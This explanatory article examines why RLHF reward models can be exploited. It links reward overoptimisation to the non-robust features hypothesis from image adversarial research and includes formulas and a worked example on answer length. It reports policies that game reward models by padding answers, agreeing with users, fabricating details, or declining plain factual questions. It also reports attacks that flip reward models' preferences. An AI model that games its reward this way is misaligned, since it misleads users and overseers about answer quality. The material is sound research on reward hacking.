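# Non-robust predictive features as an explanation of why reward models can be exploited

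## Reward models, preference data and the problem of exploitation

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to measure how good the answer is. Developers use it in place of human judgement because people cannot grade every answer a language model produces during training. They collect a smaller set of human choices between answers, fit a reward model to those choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is called the policy.

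In 2022 OpenAI used the method on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and human judges preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and had not been trained this way. A well-known failure of the method is that a policy trained against the scores for long enough often finds ways to score better without answering better, for instance by writing longer answers or agreeing with the user. One explanation, borrowed from research on image classifiers, is that reward models rely on patterns that do predict which answer people prefer, but that a policy can reproduce without the quality that normally comes with them.

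### Preference data

Preference data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with each pair labelled to show which answer an annotator preferred. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed annotators two summaries of a Reddit post, asked which was better, and released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the work behind the 1.3-billion-parameter model above, collected comparisons faster by having about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

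Those contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so the labels are noisy. A deeper problem is that annotators' choices may not follow the standard the developer has in mind, which is the answer's substantive quality. Something like this happened in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models. Its annotators liked summaries that copied heavily from the source text, but the researchers thought the resulting summaries were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by closely training their annotators, who then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other.

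Language models can do the labelling too. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes work in which people write only a rubric and a language model annotates the pairs. This is cheaper, but any quirks of the annotating model also end up in the data.

### Fitting the reward model

Developers usually build the reward model out of a language model. They remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a small layer that outputs one number. To connect that number to the labels they use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which turns two scores into a probability:

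$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma(r(a) - r(b)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If answer *a* scores 2 and answer *b* scores 1, the formula gives σ(1) ≈ 0.73, a 73% chance that an annotator picks *a*.

Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the pairs. This term is 0.31 for a pair that the network ranks correctly by one point and 1.31 for a pair that it ranks wrongly by one point. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most developers go through the data only once because further passes lead the network to memorise particular pairs.

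The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the result. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution*, comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to such a shift, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

The formula also contains no term for substantive quality. A reward model can lower its loss by using any property of an answer that helps to predict the label, whether annotators cared about that property or it merely tended to accompany something they cared about. The standard check on a reward model, its accuracy on pairs held out of training, does not distinguish these cases either. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of those of other annotators.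 These figures are respectable given how often the annotators disagreed among themselves, but they measure accuracy on ordinary answers from ordinary models, and optimisation soon produces other kinds of answer.

### Two ways of optimising against the score

The simpler way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-N, which samples N answers from the language model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change, and a larger N means more optimization pressure. Researchers measure this pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. For best-of-N they use the formula log N − (N−1)/N. Choosing among 256 answers gives about 4.5 units (nats), and choosing among 60,000 gives only about 10.

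Reinforcement learning changes the model. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the ones that scored well, over hundreds or thousands of rounds. To keep the policy from wandering too far, developers subtract a penalty for divergence from the starting model, π_ref, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

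where x is the prompt and y the answer. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's answers close to those that the reward model saw in training, where its scores are more trustworthy.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the starting point of their own method:

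$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimal policy's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. The constant β sets how strongly the score counts. If one answer scores a point more than another, the optimal policy multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. With a very large β, the policy stays close to the starting model, while a β near zero puts nearly all the probability on whatever scores highest. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that rank all answers identically can still produce different policies.

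*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the danger with a model that gives three answers with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward mixes acceptability with an irrelevant component, and the third answer has so much of that component that it scores highest. On the model's ordinary output, the reward looks sound because it ranks the first answer above the second and correlates positively with acceptability. A tester who drew fifty answers would expect to see the third only once.

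The third answer, which is the worst, starts at odds of 1 to 24.5 against the first, which is the best. The formula multiplies those odds by exp(lead/β), where the lead is the third answer's score minus the first's. Once β falls below about 0.31 times that lead, the worst answer is more likely than the best.

### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means optimising against a reward model past the point where actual quality stops rising and starts to fall. Practitioners had often seen this, but measuring it was expensive because tracking quality through a whole run takes a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with the six-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues, and defined quality as the score from this "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers,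 always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained "proxy" reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs. They then optimised policies against the proxies, using best-of-N and reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold score changed during optimisation.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, reached a peak and then declined. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-N followed

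$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

with constants a and b that depend on the proxy. For reinforcement learning the last term becomes b log d. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. They had settled on this form using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, which means a gentler decline. More preference data also helped, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later found that it helps slowly, with the best attainable gold score growing with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the runs of Gao and colleagues, the divergence penalty only acted like early stopping, so the policy travelled less far but had no better gold score at any given distance. They caution that this result may depend on their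 training settings.

The most obvious account of an imperfect proxy is that it equals the gold score plus random noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for lucky noise, so the gold score rises less than the proxy. Gao and colleagues found that, for normally distributed gold scores and well-behaved independent noise, the expected gold score still rises whenever the proxy score does. If the gold score and the noise have equal variance, the expected gold score rises half as much as the proxy score. Noise of this kind therefore cannot explain why the gold score falls rather than levelling off.

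They attribute the decline mainly to the policy producing answers outside the range on which the proxy was trained. A feature such as length may correlate with quality throughout the training data but not outside it. Optimising a flawed proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four possible courses for the true reward, including steady improvement and immediate decline. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimisation reaches.

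Gao and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of this design. The gold model acts as the annotator, so the labels are correct by definition and the curves measure only the gap between the reward model and its labels. The curves cannot measure the gap between the labels and what people actually want, which also exists in real training.

Overoptimisation still occurs in recent work. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama policies against proxy reward models from the same two families. They applied a divergence penalty and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. Over 600 steps, the proxy score rose steadily while the gold score flattened out. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched in the gold score. In one run, that share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, so nearly all of the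 later proxy gain was unmatched. The gold score barely fell, which they attribute to the penalty. The models were small, with one to two billion parameters, and the percentages should not be applied to commercial systems.

### Adversarial examples

Image classifiers had shown a similar weakness years earlier. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so slightly that a person would still classify it the same way, but the network gets it wrong. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the example of a network that recognises a panda in a photograph, but classifies the picture as a wombat once some almost invisible noise is added. Random noise would rarely do this. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such alterations by searching for those that maximised the network's error.

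A policy in training runs much the same sort of search against the reward model. Direct attacks on reward models also succeed. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, changed a few words of an input without changing its meaning, and a leading reward model reversed its preference between two answers. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to look for bad answers with high scores. Several of the best reward models gave its answers high scores even when the answers had no punctuation or had random text in the middle.

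Early evidence from image classifiers counts against explaining all this as accidents of training. A large network fitted to limited data will have flaws that a determined search can find, but a flaw peculiar to one network has no reason to reappear in another. Szegedy and colleagues reported that the same alteration could fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called this generalisation across architectures and training sets the most intriguing fact about adversarial examples.

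The evidence for reward models is less clear. Wang and colleagues drew the training pairs for their Qwen and Llama proxies from a single pool and matched the two at 79.8% accuracy, yet the policies trained against them learned nearly opposite exploits. Those trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% and 95% before training. Those trained against the Llama proxy did so in only 17% and 30%, but they left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, typically giving advice on how to look up the answer instead. The contrast seems to reflect a difference between the models more than a pattern in their shared data. However, matching their accuracy required training the Qwen proxy on 3,000 pairs and the Llama proxy on 20,000, so the two did not learn from quite the same data.

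Exploits may be flaws peculiar to one trained reward model, or they may use patterns that really are in the preference data. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the flaws are peculiar to one model, a second reward model trained from scratch should expose most of them. If the exploits use real patterns in the data, every reward model that fits the data well will tend to share them, and better fitting will not help.

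## What a non-robust predictive feature is

Image classifiers allowed a fairly direct test of whether exploits come from flaws in one network or from patterns in its data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but that people cannot see and a tiny change to the image can reverse. On this account, standard attacks on classifiers work largely by reversing these patterns. The patterns help a network classify normal images, so relying on them is not a malfunction.

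### The definitions

In a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is any function f that takes an input x and returns a number. It might measure how furry the animal in a photograph looks, or it might be a weighted sum of pixel values with no name. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature to have mean zero and variance one, because otherwise multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as predictive.

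A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ greater than zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

where the average runs over the distribution that the training data come from. The product is positive whenever the feature and the label have the same sign, so a useful feature is one that points towards the right label on average.

Robustness depends on which alterations count. Write Δ(x) for the set of permitted alterations to x. A feature is γ-robustly useful if

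$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

The infimum is the lowest value that a permitted alteration can produce, and the adversary may choose a different alteration for each input. A useful non-robust feature satisfies the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. Permitted alterations can therefore push the average in the second condition below zero, and the feature then favours the wrong label.

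Whether a feature is robust depends on Δ. Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and Δ contained every alteration with a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. An alteration of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image, changes each number by about two brightness levels out of 255, which people do not notice.

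Linear features show where the fragility comes from. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that if f(x) is a weighted sum aᵀx divided by its standard deviation, its worst-case usefulness is its ordinary usefulness minus a penalty. The penalty is the furthest a permitted alteration can move the sum, measured in standard deviations. Goh found no useful but fragile features among the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10's trucks and frogs, but built one by adding up many weak features.

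For example, suppose that each of the 3,072 numbers in an image is shifted towards the label by 0.01 standard deviations, and that the rest is independent noise. Each number alone has a usefulness of only 0.01, but their rescaled sum has a usefulness of about 0.48. An adversary who can shift every number by 0.02 standard deviations can reduce the sum's usefulness to about −0.48.

### Why ordinary training does not separate the two kinds

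In this framework a classifier adds up its features with weights w_f and a constant b, then predicts the sign of the total. Training lowers a loss, the simplest of which is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y\cdot\Big(b+\sum_f w_f\, f(x)\Big)\Big]$$

Each feature enters this loss only through its usefulness, E[y·f(x)]. The set of allowed perturbations, Δ, does not appear in the loss, just as substantive quality does not appear in the loss developers use to train reward models. If an invisible texture predicts "cat" slightly better than the shape of the ears, training gives the texture more weight.

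Before each update, adversarial training searches the permitted alterations Δ for the one that raises the loss most on each image, then trains the model on the altered images. Relying on non-robust features no longer lowers the loss, because the alterations reverse them. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on normal images, from 95.3% to 90.8% in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

### A training set with only robust features

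If fragile networks result from fragile features in the data, removing those features should make ordinary training produce a robust network. Nobody can delete features from photographs directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training image, they took a random second image and gradually changed its pixels until it produced the same response in the network's last internal layer as the original. They then gave the changed image the original's label. Because they had chosen the second image without regard to that label, anything left of it should not help predict the label, and only the features that the robust network used should still be informative.

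They then trained a new network on these rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified CIFAR-10 photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, alterations up to 0.25 | Accuracy, alterations up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
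| Ordinary, images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Only the adversarial row uses a different training method, so ordinary training cannot by itself make networks fragile. However, networks trained on the rebuilt images gained only part of the robustness, and later tests found less. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an attacker could change every pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels, accuracy was 61.6% for the adversarially trained network and 2.0% for the one trained on rebuilt images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also found little robustness under a stronger suite of attacks, and concluded that the data cannot be the only source of the fragility.

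Crawford and colleagues instead suggest that the filter lets some non-robust features through. When they attacked the network trained on rebuilt images with alterations of that size, most of the successful attacks still worked by changing predictive features. That makes sense if robust features are partly made of non-robust ones. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) trained networks so that only non-robust features could help them, then tested them on images in which only robust features should be informative. If the two kinds were unrelated, these networks should have done no better than chance. They scored 22% to 24% on a nine-class set of animal photographs, where guessing would give about 11%, though they barely beat guessing on CIFAR-10. A non-robust feature may therefore respond to a small fragment of something meaningful, such as a cat's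 whiskers, rather than to an unrelated artefact of the dataset.

### Training on mislabelled images

The stronger evidence comes from a relabelling experiment. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class and altered the image by at most 0.5 so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the altered image with that class. A picture that still looks like a cat might be labelled "deer", so the whole training set looks mislabelled to a person.

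They made two versions of the dataset. In one, they chose the target class at random for each image. In the other, the target was always the next class on the list, so it was deer for every cat and frog for every dog. They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on normal photographs with the correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset (nine animal classes) |
|---|---|---|
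| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The new networks had trained on pictures of cats labelled "deer", yet they often recognised real deer. They can only have learned to do this from the alterations to those pictures.

This result is hard to explain if adversarial examples only exploit accidents of one network. Suppose the original network had a blind spot, a direction in which a small step produces the answer "deer" for no good reason. The altered images would all contain that step, and a new network could learn to associate it with the label. But normal photographs of deer don't contain the step, so learning it wouldn't help the new network classify them. For the new network to be accurate on normal photographs, the alterations must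 contain something that real deer also have.

The second network must be learning features from the altered images, and those features must be predictive, because otherwise they would not help it on normal images. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) raises a version of another explanation, that the altered images transfer a copy of the first network to the second. It shows that networks can also learn from another network's mistakes, or from its answers on an unrelated dataset. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team's reply to its critics, points out that the effect persists when the two networks have different architectures, which rules out a copy of the weights.

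The findings have replicated well. The journal Distill invited other researchers to comment on them, and the two who reran the relabelling experiment reproduced its result despite starting out sceptical (Engstrom, Gilmer et al., 2019, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*).

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target version on five kinds of medical image. On one set of tissue images, training on the relabelled data gave 59.2% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. To measure how useful such features are in practice, they also compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one. The ordinary network was more accurate on unaltered tissue images (88.6% against 76.1%) but less accurate after blurring, noise and similar corruptions (24.9% against 45.8%).

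A feature's usefulness is an average over many images, so a useful feature can still mislead on individual unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an adversarially trained network is right and an ordinary one wrong on 4% to 5% of ImageNet's test photographs. Filtering out fine detail let the ordinary network classify 31.8% of these correctly. That figure probably overstates how often fine detail caused the errors, because the ordinary network had misclassified all the selected images, so no change could lower its accuracy.

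### Leakage, and why the fixed targets matter

The random-target figure of 63.3% is the more impressive one, but robust features may account for some of it. Altering an image towards "deer" may also make its robust features very slightly more deer-like. With random targets, the visible content of the images is unrelated to the labels, so a new network can learn from even this faint trace.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect by training a linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only ten provably robust features. With random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs, so a substantial part of the original result could come from robust features. This is a lower bound, since more complicated robust features might leak more. Ilyas and colleagues got a similar result in their own control, where they altered the images against an adversarially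 trained network, which should leave few non-robust features to learn from. Random targets still gave 25.2% accuracy.

Fixed targets remove the problem because every image labelled "deer" is visibly a cat. A network that learns from visible content will call real cats deer and get almost everything wrong. Goh's linear classifier scored 6.8% on this version, worse than guessing, and Goh found no evidence of leakage. The 43.7% accuracy is therefore better evidence than the 63.3%, although it is lower. The medical study used only random targets, so leakage may account for some of its accuracy.

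Fixed targets also show which kind of feature a network relies on more when the two conflict. The network trained by Ilyas and colleagues gave 43.7% of normal photographs the correct label and 16.2% the shifted label, which is the one the visible content of its training images would suggest. When they built the training set with an adversarially trained network instead, 5.8% got the correct label and 65.5% the shifted one.

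Engstrom and colleagues cite this preference in their replies, but it seems to depend on the details of the attack. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) reports 33.2% correct and 27.3% shifted with a limit on Euclidean length, but 23.7% correct and 40.4% shifted with a limit on the change to each pixel value. Crawford and colleagues got 33.4% correct, and Springer and colleagues 21.9%. All of these are well above 10%, so the features clearly exist and are predictive, but how strongly networks favour them over visible content is less settled.

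### Transfer between networks

The hypothesis also explains why an alteration made to cause errors in one network often causes errors in another. If the fragile patterns are in the data, two networks trained on separate samples from the same source will tend to learn many of the same ones, so reversing those patterns causes errors in both.

Ilyas and colleagues tested a consequence of this by making a fixed-target training set with a ResNet-50 and training five other architectures on it. Architectures that learned more from the set should be those that pick up the same non-robust features as the ResNet-50, so they should also be easier to fool with adversarial examples made for it. The results showed this correlation, but five architectures are weak evidence, and an architecture that resembles the ResNet-50 in other ways might score high on both measures. Better support came from a critic,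 Nakkiran, who deliberately made adversarial examples that do not transfer and found that networks could not learn from them.

### Vulnerability as a mismatch of geometries

Ilyas and colleagues also solved a simple case exactly. Two classes form Gaussian clouds around the points μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ, and the classifier knows both μ and Σ perfectly. It measures distance relative to the spread of the data, so a short step counts as a long one in any direction where the data hardly vary. The adversary pays a penalty, with weight C, for the plain Euclidean size of each alteration. In d dimensions, the extra loss that the adversary can cause is

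$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I+(C\,\Sigma-I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big]-d$$

For a fixed total variance, the extra loss is smallest when the data spread equally in every direction, so that the classifier and the adversary measure distance in the same way. In two dimensions with C = 2, variances of 1 and 1 give an extra loss of 6, while variances of 1.4 and 0.6 give about 36. The classifier's vulnerability comes entirely from the mismatch between the two measures of distance, since it has no bug and no shortage of data. Adversarial training reduces the mismatch by blending the learned covariance with the identity matrix, which makes the classifier less sensitive along directions in which the data vary little.

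### Problems with the definition

The formal definition covers more than Ilyas and colleagues intended. Goh shows that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though only its robust part is predictive. Engstrom and colleagues agree but reply that the fixed-target experiment rules this case out. With such a mixture, the attack would reverse only the useless part, and the robust part would teach the new network the wrong label, so accuracy on normal photographs would collapse.

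Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous. For any robust feature, one can define a second function that agrees with it on every input the data can contain but gives the opposite value on altered inputs. This second function is exactly as useful as the first and completely non-robust. So if any function can count as a feature, every dataset with a robust feature also has non-robust ones.

This seems right, so the definition is informative only for features that trained networks compute. Engstrom and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that data can contain such features without every model learning them. Anyone who applies the definition to something else, such as a reward model, has to show that the trained model responds to the feature.

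### Adversarial examples that carry no feature

Nakkiran's main objection is experimental. He trained one target network and ten others that differed only in their random starting weights. He then searched for alterations that pushed the target network towards a wrong class while keeping the other ten on the right one. In symbols, the search minimised

$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\,[L(f_i, x, y)]$$

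where f is the target network, the f_i are the other ten, t is the wrong class and y the right one. An alteration that uses a pattern the networks share raises the second term, so the search avoids such patterns.

When the change to each pixel value was limited, these alterations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but moved a newly trained network to the same wrong class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard alterations. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. The network trained on his images gave the correct label to 2.5% of normal photographs and the shifted label to 75.9%. It had learned from what the pictures showed, because the alterations contained no useful features to learn.

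He also built a task that has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. The images are all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But once a ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images had memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 were enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data.

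*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade, 2020) likewise identifies memorised label noise as a cause of vulnerability. It also reports wrong labels in CIFAR-10, although removing them was not enough to make networks robust. Preference data contain far more label noise than CIFAR-10, so this mechanism could make reward models vulnerable too.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed adversarial examples cannot be bugs, and the original paper has a footnote to that effect. They claim that fixing every bug would still leave networks vulnerable as long as useful non-robust features remain. The reply is fair, though the paper's title suggests the stronger claim. Both sides agree that the two kinds of adversarial example exist and that standard attacks tend to find the kind that uses features.

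### Usefulness in other kinds of learning

Li and colleagues question whether these features should count as useful, since a meaningless mark in the corner of every deer photograph would also predict the label. They propose that a useful feature should help under several training methods, including ones that use no labels. They built non-robust datasets by the rebuilding procedure described above, with an ordinary network as the filter. They then trained networks on these datasets in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three were matching different views of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They used a simple classifier on top of each network to measure how much it had learned, as a fraction of what the same method achieved on normal images.

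The non-robust images did well when models were trained with labels, but their worst fraction across the four methods on CIFAR-10 was 0.307, compared with 0.791 for images rebuilt from robust features. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, the worst fractions were 0.134 for the non-robust images and 0.672 for the robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

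These experiments limit what the features can be, but they do not refute the hypothesis. A feature is useful in the original sense if it correlates with the label, and a shortcut that works only for predicting labels still correlates strongly with them. The experiments make it less plausible that non-robust features capture much about what an image depicts beyond its class. They also narrow the prediction about transfer, which should hold between models that learned the same task in the same way but may fail between other models.

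### Telling features from bugs

Both kinds of adversarial example exist, which raises the question of how common each is. Crawford and colleagues define an adversarial bug as an adversarial example that does not work by adding or removing a predictive feature of the data. To detect one, they train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and compare the copies' average output before and after the alteration. They divide the change by the typical difference between normal images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the copies respond as if the image had really changed class, while a value near 0 means the alteration affects only the attacked network.

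For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the mix depends heavily on the size of the attack. When the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 1 brightness level, 64.3% of the successful adversarial examples scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% at 3 levels, 14.5% at 5 and 0.2% at 8. Exploiting bugs apparently takes smaller changes than altering the predictive features, but standard attacks almost always alter those features once the attacker is allowed changes large enough to do so.

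Crawford and colleagues checked the measure in two ways. First, they reran the relabelling experiment with bugs made by Nakkiran's method. The new networks learned essentially nothing from the bugs, as their accuracy on normal photographs was 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones. Second, they applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes to the altered images. Standard adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the bugs went back to the correct label.

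The two weaknesses also call for different training methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change a little, cut the share of bugs at 1 brightness level from 64.3% to 27.8%. It left the average Euclidean length of the alteration needed to change the predictive features at 0.38, while adversarial training raised that length to 1.61.

All of this assumes that networks with different random starting weights learn nearly the same features. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption will fail for some architectures and datasets, particularly where performance varies a lot between training runs. Then a real pattern in the data that only some of the networks learn could be mistaken for a bug.

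## Applying the definition to reward models

Ilyas and colleagues wrote their definitions for a classifier that handles one image at a time. A reward model learns from pairs of answers, and a policy exploits it by writing new answers, so both definitions need adapting before anyone can test whether length or flattery meets them.

### Usefulness and robustness for pairs

Take a prompt x with two answers, a and b. Set y = +1 if the annotator preferred a and y = −1 if the annotator preferred b. A cue c gives each answer a number, such as its word count. Write Δc for c(x,a) − c(x,b), rescaled to have variance one across the preference data. The cue is ρ-useful if

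$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot \Delta c\,] \ge \rho$$

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. A property that varies between prompts but is the same in both answers, such as the topic, is therefore not useful in this sense.

Robustness needs a set of permitted changes. Let T(x,a) contain every answer that the policy could produce in place of a and that has the same substantive quality. With the same rescaling as before, the cue is γ-robustly useful if

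$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{a'\in T(x,a),\; b'\in T(x,b)} y\cdot\big(c(x,a')-c(x,b')\big)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful cue is non-robust if it fails this condition for every γ ≥ 0. Rewriting the answers without changing the quality of either can then make the cue point towards the rejected answer on average.

For reward models, the definition requires changes to keep quality fixed, whereas the original definition for images required them to be small. A change of two brightness levels per pixel can't turn a cat into a deer, but inserting the word "not" can reverse an answer's meaning, and a complete rewrite may leave the answer just as good. This definition is harder to apply than the original because someone has to judge whether quality stayed the same.

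The closest published attempt to apply the definition to reward models is *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026). It counts a reward model as unstable on a pair of answers if the model's ranking can be reversed without changing the answers' content or which one people prefer. In one example, the model ranks a correct date above a wrong one until the researchers append a warning to the correct answer and a "helpful and safe" note to the wrong one.

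To find the responsible features inside the network, the study measures how much the average absolute difference in each feature between the two answers shifts under the change. This tests a feature's fragility more directly than its usefulness. An absolute difference shows how far apart the answers are but not which one has the higher value, so a feature unrelated to the label can qualify.

### A worked example

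Suppose that every answer contains some substance, s, and some padding, p, and that annotators always prefer the answer with more substance. The reward model receives information about s only through a noisy reading of the content, m = s + e, and the answer's length, l = s + p, since both substance and padding make an answer longer. Let s, p and the reading noise e be independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero and variance one.

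Both m and l equal substance plus the same amount of noise, so the best linear score weights them equally:

$$\frac{m+l}{3} = \frac{2s+e+p}{3}$$

The score ranks pairs correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between score and substance. Here r is about 0.816, so the accuracy is 80.4%. Using m alone gives 75.0%, so a developer who judged the reward model on held-out pairs would have good reason to keep length in the score. But with length included, a unit of padding raises the score by a third of a point, half as much as a unit of substance does.

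Length also fits the adapted definition. Its usefulness is 0.56, the same as m's. If a policy adds two units of padding to the worse answer in every pair, the usefulness of length drops to −0.44, while m's doesn't change.

If the variance of padding in the policy's answers rises from 1 to 9, the score's accuracy falls to 68.0%. Once the variance passes 3, the reward model would be more accurate if it ignored length. The reward model has no bug, and its formula is still the best linear one for its training data.

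Length in this example is a mixture of the kind Goh described for images. It combines a robust part that makes it predictive with a useless part that changes when the input is manipulated. Length is still just as exploitable, because the reward model cannot separate the two parts, so padding raises the score.

The example also assumes that the reward model relies on length exactly as much as it should. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on artificial data with two features. One gave the right label 90% of the time. The other was less reliable but much larger in the input, and so easier for a network to extract. Linear models combined the two almost optimally. Networks with even one layer of nonlinear units relied too heavily on the easier feature, and deeper networks relied on it even more. The experiments did not involve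 text, but length is surely easier to extract from an answer than the soundness of its argument.

Ordinary accuracy would hardly reveal such a bias. If the reward model in the example gave length twice the weight it gave m, its accuracy on the original pairs would fall only from 80.4% to 79.6%. A unit of padding would then raise the reward two-thirds as much as a unit of substance, and accuracy would fall to 64.6% if the padding variance were 9.

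### How a policy differs from an image attacker

An image attacker may change anything within a fixed distance of the original. For a policy, the divergence penalty and the starting model set the limit. Under reinforcement learning with β = 0.1, an answer that starts out a million times less likely than another becomes the more likely of the two if its reward is more than about 1.4 points higher. Best-of-256 would almost never return that answer, because the starting model would almost never write it. The permitted changes therefore depend on the optimisation method, and the same cue can be robust under best-of-N and non-robust under reinforcement learning. In practice, reinforcement learning also has to sample an answer before it can make it more likely, so the formula overstates how easily it can find such answers.

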